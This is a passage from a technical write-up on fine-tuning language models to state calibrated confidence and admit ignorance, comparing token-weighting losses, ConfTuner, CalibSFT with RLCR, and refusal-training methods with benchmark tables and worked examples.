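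| Model | Benchmarks | Before training | Ordinary SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| | General | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
| | General | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| | General | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

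The models learned nearly as much mathematics with EAFT as with ordinary SFT, and every model forgot less. They learned less with DFT than with ordinary SFT here, and two of the three also forgot more. The large gains from DFT in the experiments by Wu and colleagues therefore don't carry over to every model and dataset.

### Why these rules can suppress honest spans

The main experiments behind these rules test models on mathematics, code, science, medicine and tool use. None of them involves training on confidence statements or admissions of ignorance, so the claims about honesty below are inferences from the formulas and related tests.

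Suppose an example answer begins "I'm not sure", and the model gives the first token a probability of 0.02. Ordinary SFT pushes that token's logit up by 0.98. DFT weights the token by its probability, which cuts the push fiftyfold, to about 0.02. If the model then gives "sure" a probability of 0.8 after "I'm not", that token gets a weight of 0.8. DFT therefore trains the wording of an admission of uncertainty far more than the decision to make one.

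A hand-set weight of 50 could offset the cut at first, but the combined weight would grow as the model learned, reaching 25 when the opening token's probability was 0.5. It would be simpler to exempt marked spans from DFT.

ProFit with a threshold of 0.1 gives the same token no weight, and InfoSFT gives it a weight of 0.13, roughly a tenth of the maximum. EAFT's weight depends on how the model spreads its probability over the alternatives. The weight is about 0.08 if one other opening has a probability of 0.95, and about 0.90 if the probability is spread evenly over fourteen other openings. EAFT therefore gives an admission little weight when the model is about to state a falsehood confidently, which is when an admission would help most. Diao and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, that EAFT can preserve the original model's errors when it is confidently wrong or hallucinating.

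These rules can also change the balance between pushes, and so the probability that the model settles on. Suppose a share p of the examples that the model cannot tell apart open with an admission, and the rest open with one other token. Under DFT, the net push on the admission's logit is

$$p\,q(1-q) - (1-p)(1-q)\,q = q(1-q)(2p-1)$$

This is negative whenever p is below one half. DFT then drives the admission towards zero, however likely it was at the start. The same calculation for the other rules, with the admission starting at 2%, gives these long-run probabilities:

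| Rule | 10% of examples admit ignorance | 30% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| EAFT | 10% | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| DFT | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| ProFit (threshold 0.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PriFT-prob | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5% | 16% |
| PriFT-mass | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| InfoSFT | 11% | 26% | 74% | 89% |

EAFT reaches the same result as ordinary SFT because its weight is the same whichever token the example contains, though it may take much longer to get there. DFT is also slow to reach its 100%. When 70% of examples admit ignorance, its first net push is 0.008, compared with 0.68 for ordinary SFT. The table covers only cases that the model cannot tell apart. When it can tell them apart, DFT eventually learns the right opening for each, but ProFit would still ignore an admission that started below its threshold.

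Stated confidence has the same problem. If seven in ten indistinguishable examples state 90% and three state 30%, a model trained with DFT ends up stating 90% every time. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats DFT as essentially equivalent to minimising 1 − q. This rewards the model for predicting the next token correctly as often as possible, which it does best by always giving the most common answer, so the loss is not a proper scoring rule. A developer who wants calibrated confidence probably shouldn't use DFT on the confidence figures.

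The closest direct test used a different kind of unfamiliar opening. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 mathematics solutions that began with a start-of-reasoning marker, to which the model initially assigned very low probability. The model did not learn the format with either DFT or InfoSFT. Accuracy on a set of AMC competition problems was 43.7% before training, 52.4% after two passes of ordinary SFT, 47.5% after InfoSFT and 38.1% after DFT.

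This supports their criticism that rules which downweight unlikely tokens often suppress the behaviour that SFT is meant to introduce, but it also shows that their own rule can do the same. One pass of ordinary SFT followed by one of InfoSFT worked better, reaching 50.9% on AMC and the best results on the harder AIME problems. For honesty training, the equivalent would be to use ordinary SFT until admissions are no longer rare, then switch rules. Another option is to take the token weights from a model that already produces the desired behaviour.

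### When unlikely tokens are noise

There is a serious case for downweighting unlikely tokens. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro label the tokens in several answers to the same question as essential to the reasoning or replaceable. Most of the low-probability tokens were labeled replaceable. A training set contains one of many valid phrasings, and ordinary SFT pushes hardest where that phrasing differs from the model's own. One token with probability 0.02 pushes the logits about as much as a hundred tokens with probability 0.99. *Token Cleaning* (2025) similarly treats uninformative tokens as noisy labels and filters them out before training.

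ProFit's results fit this account, at least for some models. After training on 2,000 examples, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.3% on five benchmarks with ProFit and 41.4% with ordinary SFT. Most of the difference came from avoiding damage on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where ordinary SFT cut accuracy from 82.5% to 55.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, ProFit led by only 0.3 points. Diao and colleagues found more direct evidence of harm. Masking tokens in the bottom 15% for both probability and entropy nearly eliminated forgetting on their benchmarks.

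Unlikely tokens can also carry the knowledge that training is supposed to add. On Natural Questions, a set of factual queries from real users, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. *PriFT* trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical questions using only half of the answer tokens. Training on the half to which the original model assigned lower probabilities raised accuracy from 31.4% to 35.7%, and training on the other half lowered it to 30.6%.

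The best explanation of this pattern comes from Li and colleagues, who compared losses across 27 benchmarks and found that the better loss depends on how well the original model already predicts the training answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the tokens of its mathematics data an average probability of 0.81, and there the DFT-like loss performed clearly better. On medical reasoning, where the average was about 0.50, the two losses performed equally well. On puzzles made of letters drawn with text characters, where it was about 0.01, ordinary SFT performed better. When a model seldom admits ignorance, the probability it gives such an admission is closer to that of the puzzle answers, at least at the opening token, so ordinary SFT is probably the safer choice there.

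Some admissions of ignorance are bad training examples even when the model gives them a low probability. If the model knows who wrote a book and the training answer says "I don't know", a low weight prevents some over-refusal. But probability may not identify these examples, because a model that never admits ignorance may give "I don't know" a probability of 0.02 whether or not it knows the answer. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* describes the general difficulty that an unlikely token may be useful new information or unreliable supervision. The paper also showed that no non-negative weight can reverse the push towards an example token.

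In *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of these methods, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that hard reasoning steps are difficult to tell from noise by probability or loss alone. Adding entropy has not resolved this problem, since EAFT suppresses unlikely tokens where the model is confident of something else, while RankTuner, a later rule in the survey, gives extra weight to important tokens of that kind. For admissions of ignorance, a developer can check more directly than either rule does by testing whether the model can answer the question before deciding how much weight to give the example.

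## Training confidence statements

A developer can train a model to state its confidence by measuring how often the model is right and writing that share into the training examples. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) did this with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. To their knowledge, GPT-3 was the first model shown to state calibrated confidence in its own answers.

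### Accuracy on similar questions as the label

Lin and colleagues generated arithmetic questions of many types, such as adding two-digit numbers or rounding to the nearest ten. They took GPT-3's answers to 100 questions of each type and labelled each answer with GPT-3's accuracy on that type. If GPT-3 got 59% of a type right, all 100 answers were labelled "Confidence: 59%", including the wrong ones. The question and answer formed the prompt, so the model only had to learn to produce the confidence statement.

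The training questions were mostly addition and subtraction. One test set used multiplication and division, and another asked questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". The table gives two measures of error, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gap is ECE computed over equal-sized groups, in percentage points.

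| Source of confidence | Several right answers: Brier / gap | Multiplication and division: Brier / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage after training | 0.220 / 16 | 0.155 / 19 |
| Same percentage for every answer | 0.341 / 31 | 0.153 / 9 |
| Untrained GPT-3's token probabilities | 0.374 / 34 | 0.104 / 9 |

The trained model's calibration carried over only partly to new kinds of questions. On questions with several right answers, which GPT-3 found much easier than the training questions, the model was still underconfident but clearly beat a baseline that gave every answer the same confidence. On multiplication and division, it did no better than that baseline, and the untrained model's token probabilities were better than both.

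The training labels also seem to have limited which numbers the model could use. Lin and colleagues suspected that it would state a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in training. When they trained on multiplication and division instead, few labels were above 50%, and the gap on questions with several right answers grew to 41 points.

Some evidence suggests that GPT-3 learned more than a template. When Lin and colleagues replaced ordered labels such as "low" and "high" with arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam", results improved very slightly. The model must therefore have learned what each name stood for from the training examples. A simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse on multiplication and division, with a Brier score of 0.177 against 0.127 for GPT-3 using the names. On questions with several right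 answers, the two scored nearly the same, at 0.297 and 0.290, so crude cues to difficulty might explain much of the transfer there.

### Why a heavier weight does not correct the label

A question type's accuracy is a rough label for any single answer. Lin and colleagues give the example of "10 × 10 = 100", which would get a low confidence label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Similarly, if a type has two questions and the model gets one right, the label is 50% for both. A model that states 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one has a perfect Brier score, but training penalises it for departing from the label.

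In their experiment, the Brier score on the training questions stopped improving or got worse after about 2,700 examples, even as the model fitted the labels more closely. They stopped training at that point. Giving every possible number the same larger weight would probably bring a model to that point sooner, but would not change what training leads to.

A more recent experiment tested labels and weights separately. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from Qwen3-14B's internal activations whether its answer would be right. They replaced the confidence in the model's own written answers with the probe's estimate, and then trained the base version of the model on the edited answers. One run gave extra weight to the tokens of the final confidence score. The results below are averages over three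 sets of factual questions that training did not cover:

| Confidence in the training answers | Weight on the final score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's original number | Ordinary | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Probe's estimate | Ordinary | 0.129 | 0.768 |
| Probe's estimate | Extra | 0.113 | 0.783 |

Correcting the labels cut ECE by 0.393, and the extra weight cut it by a further 0.016.

Xi and colleagues also tried labelling each answer with the model's measured accuracy on that question. These labels were closer to the truth than the probe's estimates, but the model trained on them had an ECE twice as high, at 0.227. Their explanation is that the probe's estimate depends only on information inside the model, so the model can learn to reproduce it on new questions; measured accuracy also varies for reasons the model has no access to, and the model can only memorise that variation. This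 fits the standard of honesty used here, under which a confidence statement should reflect the information the model has.

### ConfTuner and the tokenized Brier score

Both methods so far need someone to calculate a target number. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid this by changing the loss. The model first answers a question in one or two sentences and writes "Confidence:". The training program then reads the model's logits for the tokens 0 to 100 and rescales them into probabilities that sum to 1 over those tokens alone. Finally, it checks the answer and applies the tokenized Brier score:

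$$\ell(\mathbf{q}, y) = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Here q_i is the probability that the model states i%, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for each number is its squared distance from y, and the loss is the average penalty, weighted by q_i.

Suppose the model has a 67% chance of being right on questions like this one. The expected penalty for each number is then 0.67 times its penalty when right plus 0.33 times its penalty when wrong:

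| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 66% | 0.1156 | 0.4356 | 0.2212 |
| 67% | 0.1089 | 0.4489 | 0.2211 |
| 68% | 0.1024 | 0.4624 | 0.2212 |
| 80% | 0.0400 | 0.6400 | 0.2380 |
| 100% | 0.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.3300 |

If an answer has a chance η of being right, the expected penalty for stating a probability p is (p − η)² + η(1 − η). The second term does not depend on p, so the best number to state is the one nearest to η. If the model spreads probability over several numbers, its expected penalty is an average of their penalties, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The loss is therefore lowest when the model always states the nearest number, here "67".

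If ordinary SFT used the same outcomes, with "100%" after right answers and "0%" after wrong ones, a model that couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones would learn to say "100%" two times in three and "0%" otherwise. Its expected tokenized Brier score would be 0.44, twice the minimum. The ordinary loss treats the numbers as unrelated words, so when the example contains "67", it penalizes probability on "66" as much as probability on "0".

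In terms of token weights, ConfTuner puts a weight of 0 on everything except the confidence number, where it uses a different loss. Because the probabilities cover only the number tokens, the loss does not directly preserve the rest of the answer or the confidence template. Without an added ordinary SFT loss, Llama's ECE on the training dataset was 0.072 rather than 0.041, apparently because the model sometimes left out the confidence or repeated text. Qwen and Ministral did well without the added loss.

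### ConfTuner's results

Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. About 2,000 training questions were enough. Llama used the 0–100 scale, while Qwen and Ministral used 0–9. The tests covered HotpotQA and four datasets the models had not trained on: GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia), StrategyQA (questions with implicit reasoning steps) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). These are averages over all five, before and after training:

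| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 → 0.108 | 0.592 → 0.674 | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 → 0.287 | 0.616 → 0.686 | 56.7% → 56.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 → 0.188 | 0.522 → 0.681 | 53.9% → 53.3% |

The averages slightly overstate ConfTuner's improvement because they include the dataset it trained on. On the other four datasets, ECE fell from 0.226 to 0.125 for Llama, from 0.315 to 0.254 for Qwen and from 0.380 to 0.210 for Ministral. The improvement is still substantial for Llama and Ministral. Qwen's calibration on school mathematics hardly changed.

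Accuracy fell slightly on average. All three models lost between 3 and 6 points on StrategyQA, but Ministral gained 5 on TruthfulQA. Some other ways of training confidence reduced accuracy more.

Much of the information needed for better confidence statements was probably in the model before training. Li and colleagues left Llama unchanged and trained only a separate output layer to read confidence from its final internal state. This raised average AUROC from the untrained model's 0.592 to 0.656, nearly four fifths of the gain from ConfTuner, which reached 0.674. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) similarly found signs that calibration training sharpens a late step that turns an existing internal signal into a stated number. An earlier hint came from GPT-3, which, with 50 examples in its prompt and no further training, was almost as well calibrated as the model that Lin and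 colleagues trained.

### From percentages to words

A model might learn which number tokens to favour without learning anything it could express another way. Li and colleagues tested this by asking ConfTuner models, which had trained only on numbers, to state "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead. AUROC, averaged over the five datasets, was:

| Model | Untrained, in words | ConfTuner, in words | ConfTuner, in numbers |
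|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.572 | 0.651 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.552 | 0.629 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.519 | 0.664 | 0.681 |

Most of the improvement remained when the models stated their confidence in words instead of percentages, so they had learned more than a preference for particular number tokens. But the test kept much of the original format. The prompt defined "high" as 66% to 100% and the other words similarly, and the confidence still came after the answer in a line beginning "Confidence:". A model could therefore pass by choosing a percentage internally and converting it to a word. The word format also failed completely for Ministral on StrategyQA, where the AUROC was exactly 0.5, which is chance level.

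Another test on Llama dropped the template and asked the model to express its uncertainty in its answer. GPT-4o then estimated a percentage from phrases such as "I'm fairly certain". ConfTuner's AUROC was 0.682, compared with 0.624 for the untrained model given the same request, and its ECE was 0.148, compared with 0.191. This is better evidence of a general tendency, but the gains are smaller because the untrained model's free wording was already better calibrated than its percentages.

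A model can also state inconsistent confidence across formats. When Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with ConfTuner, the model's final confidence number sometimes contradicted a confidence it had stated while reasoning.

### Lower calibration error with worse discrimination

Stated confidence can move closer to accuracy on average while getting worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K math problems instead of HotpotQA, its ECE on HotpotQA still improved from 0.480 to 0.231, but its AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.655.

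Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same split in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model's own highly rewarded answers more likely, so this result is related evidence and not a test of token weights. The method they studied most closely, RLCR, gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between stated confidence and outcome. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and two similar methods, ECE fell from about 24–26% to 8–14%, but AUROC also fell, from about 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68.

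An invented example shows how both can happen. A model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, and it uses only two confidence values:

| | Higher value | Lower value | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100%, on 36 right and 8 wrong answers | 80%, on 24 right and 32 wrong | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| After training | 70%, on 42 right and 20 wrong answers | 50%, on 18 right and 20 wrong | 0.02 | 0.60 |

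Average confidence drops from 89% to 62%, close to the accuracy of 60%, which removes nearly all of the calibration error. But half of the wrong answers now have the higher confidence value, up from a fifth, so confidence has become a worse guide to which answers are right.

The squared penalty doesn't favour this outcome. In the example, the Brier score improves from 0.29 to 0.23, but it would have improved to 0.20 if the model had kept its original ranking and restated its two values as 82% and 43%. Training rewards good discrimination but may not produce it, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the numbers the model uses before training.

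They call this starting distribution the confidence prior. In three models they tested, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. For a model that chooses among confidence values with probabilities π_i, they prove that the gradient on each value's logit is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

where u_i is the expected reward for stating that value and J is the average reward. A value that the model almost never states therefore gets almost no push, however good it would be.

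Suppose the model gives "90%" a probability of 0.99 and "30%" a probability of 0.01, and its answer is wrong. The squared penalties are 0.81 and 0.09, and the push towards "30%" is only 0.007. Ordinary SFT on an example with "30%" as the target would give a push of 0.99, about 140 times as large. Reinforcement learning is also limited to learning from values the model happens to generate, and there is a 92% chance that none of the responses in a group of eight contains "30%".

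ConfTuner's loss has the same gradient, but it covers every number at once and involves no randomness. Small updates can still add up. If Ministral was overconfident throughout HotpotQA, its confidence before training must have averaged about 99%, yet ConfTuner reduced its ECE there from 0.677 to 0.103.

After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still relied on a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on the harder MinervaMath benchmark than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 10 points lower. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement-trained models mostly gave the same few confidence values to right and wrong answers.

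AUROC does not always fall, however. The fall appears in measurements taken during training, but in final tests averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks, four of the five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues compared had a higher AUROC than the untrained model. The evidence more strongly supports the conclusion that a drop in ECE is a poor indicator of whether discrimination has improved.

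### CalibSFT and the spread of confidence values

CalibSFT is a short supervised stage that Wang and colleagues add before reinforcement learning, so that the model starts with a wider range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response the label

$$c = 0.5 \times \text{share of the 50 responses that are right} + 0.5 \times \text{outcome of this response}$$

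If the model solves a question in 20 of 50 attempts, right answers get a label of 70% and wrong ones 20%. The average label still matches the 40% success rate. In a smaller comparison on mathematics, this blend produced an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.73 for success rates alone and 0.68 for outcomes alone.

The model answers many questions correctly every time or incorrectly every time, so 61% of these labels are exactly 0% or 100%. CalibSFT therefore balances the training data by drawing 349 responses for each of 100 label values. On a held-out set, this reduced the share of the trained model's statements at the extremes from 76% to 14%. The effective number of values in use, a measure that discounts rare ones, rose from about 3 to 30.

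A wider spread is not better discrimination in itself. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones on the question above, it will learn to state 70% in two fifths of cases and 20% in the rest, more or less at random. In fact, AUROC was slightly lower with balancing than without it, at 0.80 against 0.82. The benefit comes later, when reinforcement learning can try more values and reward the ones that fit. The next table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks, the kind of question used in training, and eight general ones:

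| Training of Qwen3-8B | Mathematics: ECE / AUROC | General: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.66 |
| CalibSFT | 0.14 / 0.80 | 0.25 / 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.14 / 0.82 | 0.31 / 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 / 0.86 | 0.18 / 0.71 |

CalibSFT followed by RLCR did best on every measure. On the general benchmarks, the three most common values made up 66% of all confidence statements after RLCR alone, but only 10% when CalibSFT came first.

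CalibSFT alone made the model's confidence better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers in mathematics, but worse on general questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on both. The supervised stage seems to have given the model some ability to tell when its mathematical answers are wrong, but outside mathematics it seems to have mostly taught the model to be less confident.

Balancing the labels also distorts calibration because it effectively weights examples by their stated confidence, giving more weight to the rarer values. On GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B gets about 95% of questions right, ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31 after CalibSFT. Overconfidence could account for at most 0.05 of that, so nearly all of it was new underconfidence. RLCR then brought ECE back to 0.03. A developer who stopped after the supervised stage would have a model that states too little confidence in many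 of its correct answers to school arithmetic problems.

### How much the weight matters

The CalibSFT loss gives half its weight to the confidence statement and half to the rest of the response, however long that is. If a response has 2,996 tokens of reasoning and answer and 4 tokens of confidence, this is equivalent to a weight of 749 on each confidence token. Wang and colleagues compared this loss with several alternatives on the mathematics benchmarks, without any reinforcement learning:

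| Loss | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every token | 58.5% | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| Half on confidence, half on the rest | 58.5% | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Confidence alone | 43.6% | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| CalibSFT: half on confidence, half on the rest of correct responses only | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The first two rows are a direct test of upweighting. The extra weight greatly improved both calibration and discrimination without reducing accuracy. These gains look very different from the small one that Xi and colleagues found.

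The length of training may explain part of the difference. CalibSFT makes only about 1.3 passes through its data, with a low learning rate and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. Under equal weights, the few confidence tokens probably have too little influence for the model to learn their labels in that time. In the experiment by Xi and colleagues, the model had already learned most of what the new labels contained under ordinary weights, so extra weight could add less.

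Training on the confidence alone is much riskier. Accuracy fell by about 15 points here, presumably because nothing in the loss trained the model to preserve its reasoning. Qwen and Ministral lost less than a point with ConfTuner, which also trained on confidence alone, but it used short answers and far fewer examples, and changed only small add-on matrices in the network. The effect on reasoning can also be useful. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) masked everything except confidence labels at intermediate points in the reasoning, and the trained model could reach the same answers with substantially shorter reasoning.

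### What good discrimination can come from

A rise in AUROC is better evidence than a fall in ECE that the model has learned to recognise its errors, but it can have several causes. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent in simulated environments to state, at every step, its chance of completing the task. In one environment, ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, but the agent could have achieved much of that by learning its overall success rate. AUROC in the first few steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a control rewarded only for using the correct format.

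In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, a predictor that used only step number and output length matched or beat the trained model's confidence in two of three environments. Hathidara then removed the part of the confidence that these two cues could explain. The remainder had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with near chance for the untrained model. Training had therefore added something beyond these cues, though less than the headline figures suggest.

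The improvement was mostly in recognising which tasks the model would fail. Distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task was harder. Xi and colleagues found the same limit in their probe, which had an AUROC of only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B when comparing right and wrong answers to the same question. Confidence trained on such signals can warn a user that a question is difficult, but it is much less useful for choosing between two answers to it.

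Neither the probe nor the models trained on it detected consistent misconceptions. On multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, the probe's average confidence was 67%, and the other sources of confidence Xi and colleagues tested ranged from 65% to 89%. If the model believes the wrong answer, high confidence in it is honest by Friedl and colleagues' definition, but the user gets no warning that the answer may be wrong.

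## Training a model to say it does not know

Saying "I don't know" is a cruder way to express low confidence than stating a percentage, but users understand it at once. As with confidence labels, a developer has to find out which questions the model can answer before training it.

### Sorting questions into known and unknown

In the standard procedure, the developer samples several answers from the model for each training question and compares them with a reference answer. If the share of correct answers reaches a chosen threshold, the developer labels the question known and keeps an answer as the target. Otherwise, the developer labels it unknown and sets the target to "I don't know" or a similar sentence. The model is then trained on these targets with ordinary SFT.

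Yang and colleagues set out this procedure in 2023. They sampled ten answers per question and counted the question as known if at least one was correct. For known questions, the training target was one of the model's own correct answers. For the rest, it was "I apologize, but I'm not able to provide an answer to the question." They trained LLaMA2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, half of which it normally got right.

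They also tried two variants. One put a phrase such as "I'm fairly certain that" before the answers to known questions. The other kept all ten samples, so a question with three correct samples appeared three times with a correct answer and seven times with the refusal. The results on new TriviaQA questions, in percent, were:

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
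|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 | 50 | 74 |
| Prompt that permits refusal | 34 | 13 | 61 | 65 |
| Standard procedure | 48 | 10 | 69 | 71 |
| With confidence phrases | 59 | 11 | 74 | 73 |
| All ten samples kept | 68 | 16 | 76 | 69 |

Keeping all ten samples gave the highest honesty score, but part of that gain probably comes from a stricter threshold for answering. A model trained on three answers and seven refusals to a question will usually refuse, whereas the standard procedure would have trained it to answer. The results from training with confidence phrases are better evidence of improved self-knowledge, because that method used the standard threshold and raised prudence by 11 points with almost no increase in over-conservativeness.

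The model also declined to answer some new kinds of questions. With confidence phrases, it declined 80% of questions about who wrote particular papers from 2023, whose answers it could not have known, and only 4% of easy general questions. However, all the paper questions had the same form, so the model could have learned to decline questions of that form.

The model's learned ability to decline questions transferred poorly to multiple-choice questions, where prudence was 3% for the version trained with confidence phrases and 10% for the version trained with all samples kept. Adding 284 multiple-choice examples to the all-samples training data raised prudence to 79%, but also raised over-conservativeness from 4% to 45%.

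The procedure also treats every wrong answer as a sign of ignorance. Yang and colleagues argue that a model's wrong answers to trivia are more likely to be made up than to reflect false beliefs. But when the model does hold a false belief, the refusal target trains it to deny having an answer it believes.

Later models show a similar pattern. In *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,000 labelled questions per dataset. Prudence was 48–65% on questions about individual entities and 29–38% on questions written from Wikipedia articles, while over-conservativeness was 10–20% on both. They note that the labels can depend on how the prompt is worded, so a model may be able to answer some "unknown" questions correctly with a better prompt.

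### The cost of declining more often

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and training teaches it to decline when in doubt. It has strong doubt about 15 of the unknown questions and 3 of the known ones, moderate doubt about 9 and 12, and little doubt about the remaining 6 and 55. If its other answers stay the same, the results are:

| When it says "I don't know" | Times it declines | Wrong answers | Correct answers lost | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score |
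|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Strong doubt | 18 | 15 | 3 | 50% | 4% | 73% |
| Strong or moderate doubt | 39 | 6 | 15 | 80% | 21% | 79% |
| At random | 39 | 18.3 | 27.3 | 39% | 39% | 50% |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 70 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Extra weight on refusals can move a model from the second row to the third, as the tilt formula predicts. The model then gives nine fewer wrong answers but also twelve fewer correct ones, which is worthwhile only if giving a wrong answer is at least a third worse than failing to give a correct one.

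The honesty score improves because of how it weights wrong answers against lost correct ones. Declining one of the 30 unknown questions adds 1.7 points, while declining one of the 70 known questions subtracts 0.7, so a wrong answer counts as 2.3 times as bad as a lost correct one. For a model that starts with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones, the ratio would be 19. Few developers would choose that ratio deliberately, so it is better to report wrong answers and lost correct answers separately.

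In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) raise another objection to the honesty score. A model that answers half the questions correctly and declines the rest can get the same perfect score as one that answers everything correctly. Their alternative, the Truthful Helpfulness Score, multiplies the share of wrong answers by the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, then subtracts the result from the share of right answers. This score credits newly learned answers, but in the example above, one wrong answer still cancels 2.3 right ones, as under the honesty score.

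### Keeping the answer and adding doubt

A training example can also keep the answer and express doubt after it. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) sampled one answer per question from the model but always kept the reference answer as the target. It then added a question about certainty, followed by "I am sure" if the model's answer was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.

The trained models expressed doubt on 87–99% of the questions in three unanswerable sets, which included questions about invented animals. These tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that always expressed doubt would have scored 100%. Similarly, in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the model that refused most often in the factuality tests also caught the most unanswerable questions.

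A later reproduction suggests this problem is serious. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trained Llama 3.2-3B with R-Tuning, using a special IDK ("I don't know") token to express doubt. The model added the token to all of its answers about invented concepts, but also to 94% of its answers about real ones.

### Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* proposes a graded alternative called knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. The developer samples five answers to each training question from the base model, changing the three worked examples in the prompt each time. A separate judge model compares each answer with the reference. The knowledge score k is the share that are correct, and it sets the weight of the whole training example:

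$$w = \frac{5k+1}{6}$$

| Correct samples out of five | Weight | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | Reference answer, then the IDK token |
| 1 | 0.33 | Reference answer |
| 2 | 0.50 | Reference answer |
| 3 | 0.67 | Reference answer |
| 4 | 0.83 | Reference answer |
| 5 | 1.00 | Reference answer |

The knowledge weight w changes how much one question counts relative to another, while a span weight changes how much a token counts within its example. In an example with ten answer tokens and one IDK token, the IDK token has one eleventh of the example's total weight, whatever w is. A span weight of 5 on that token would raise its share to a third.

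Knowledge weighting also gives examples with an IDK token the lowest weight. Suppose the model cannot distinguish a group of questions with no correct samples from an equally large group with three correct samples. With equal weights, it would learn to add the IDK token half the time. Knowledge weighting lowers that to 20%.

The next table compares R-Tuning and knowledge weighting on Llama 3.2-3B, after training on general-knowledge questions (HaluEval), medical exam questions (MedQA) and science questions (SciQ). An answer counts as flagged if it contains the IDK token. RefuNQ and SelfAware were outside the training domain, and the table covers only their answerable questions. Their shares of wrong answers flagged were calculated from other published figures.

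| Dataset | Correct answers flagged: R-Tuning / knowledge-weighted | Wrong answers flagged: R-Tuning / knowledge-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% / 11% | 90% / 56% |
| MedQA | 75% / 22% | 90% / 51% |
| SciQ | 44% / 4% | 74% / 22% |
| RefuNQ | 73% / 20% | 92% / 55% |
| SelfAware | 71% / 17% | 94% / 53% |

The model trained with knowledge weighting flagged far fewer correct answers, but also missed many more wrong ones. Its accuracy was 0.1 to 1.9 points below ordinary SFT on the three training datasets. Its ability to separate right answers from wrong ones held up well on new datasets, which is good evidence that it learned more than the topics in its training data.

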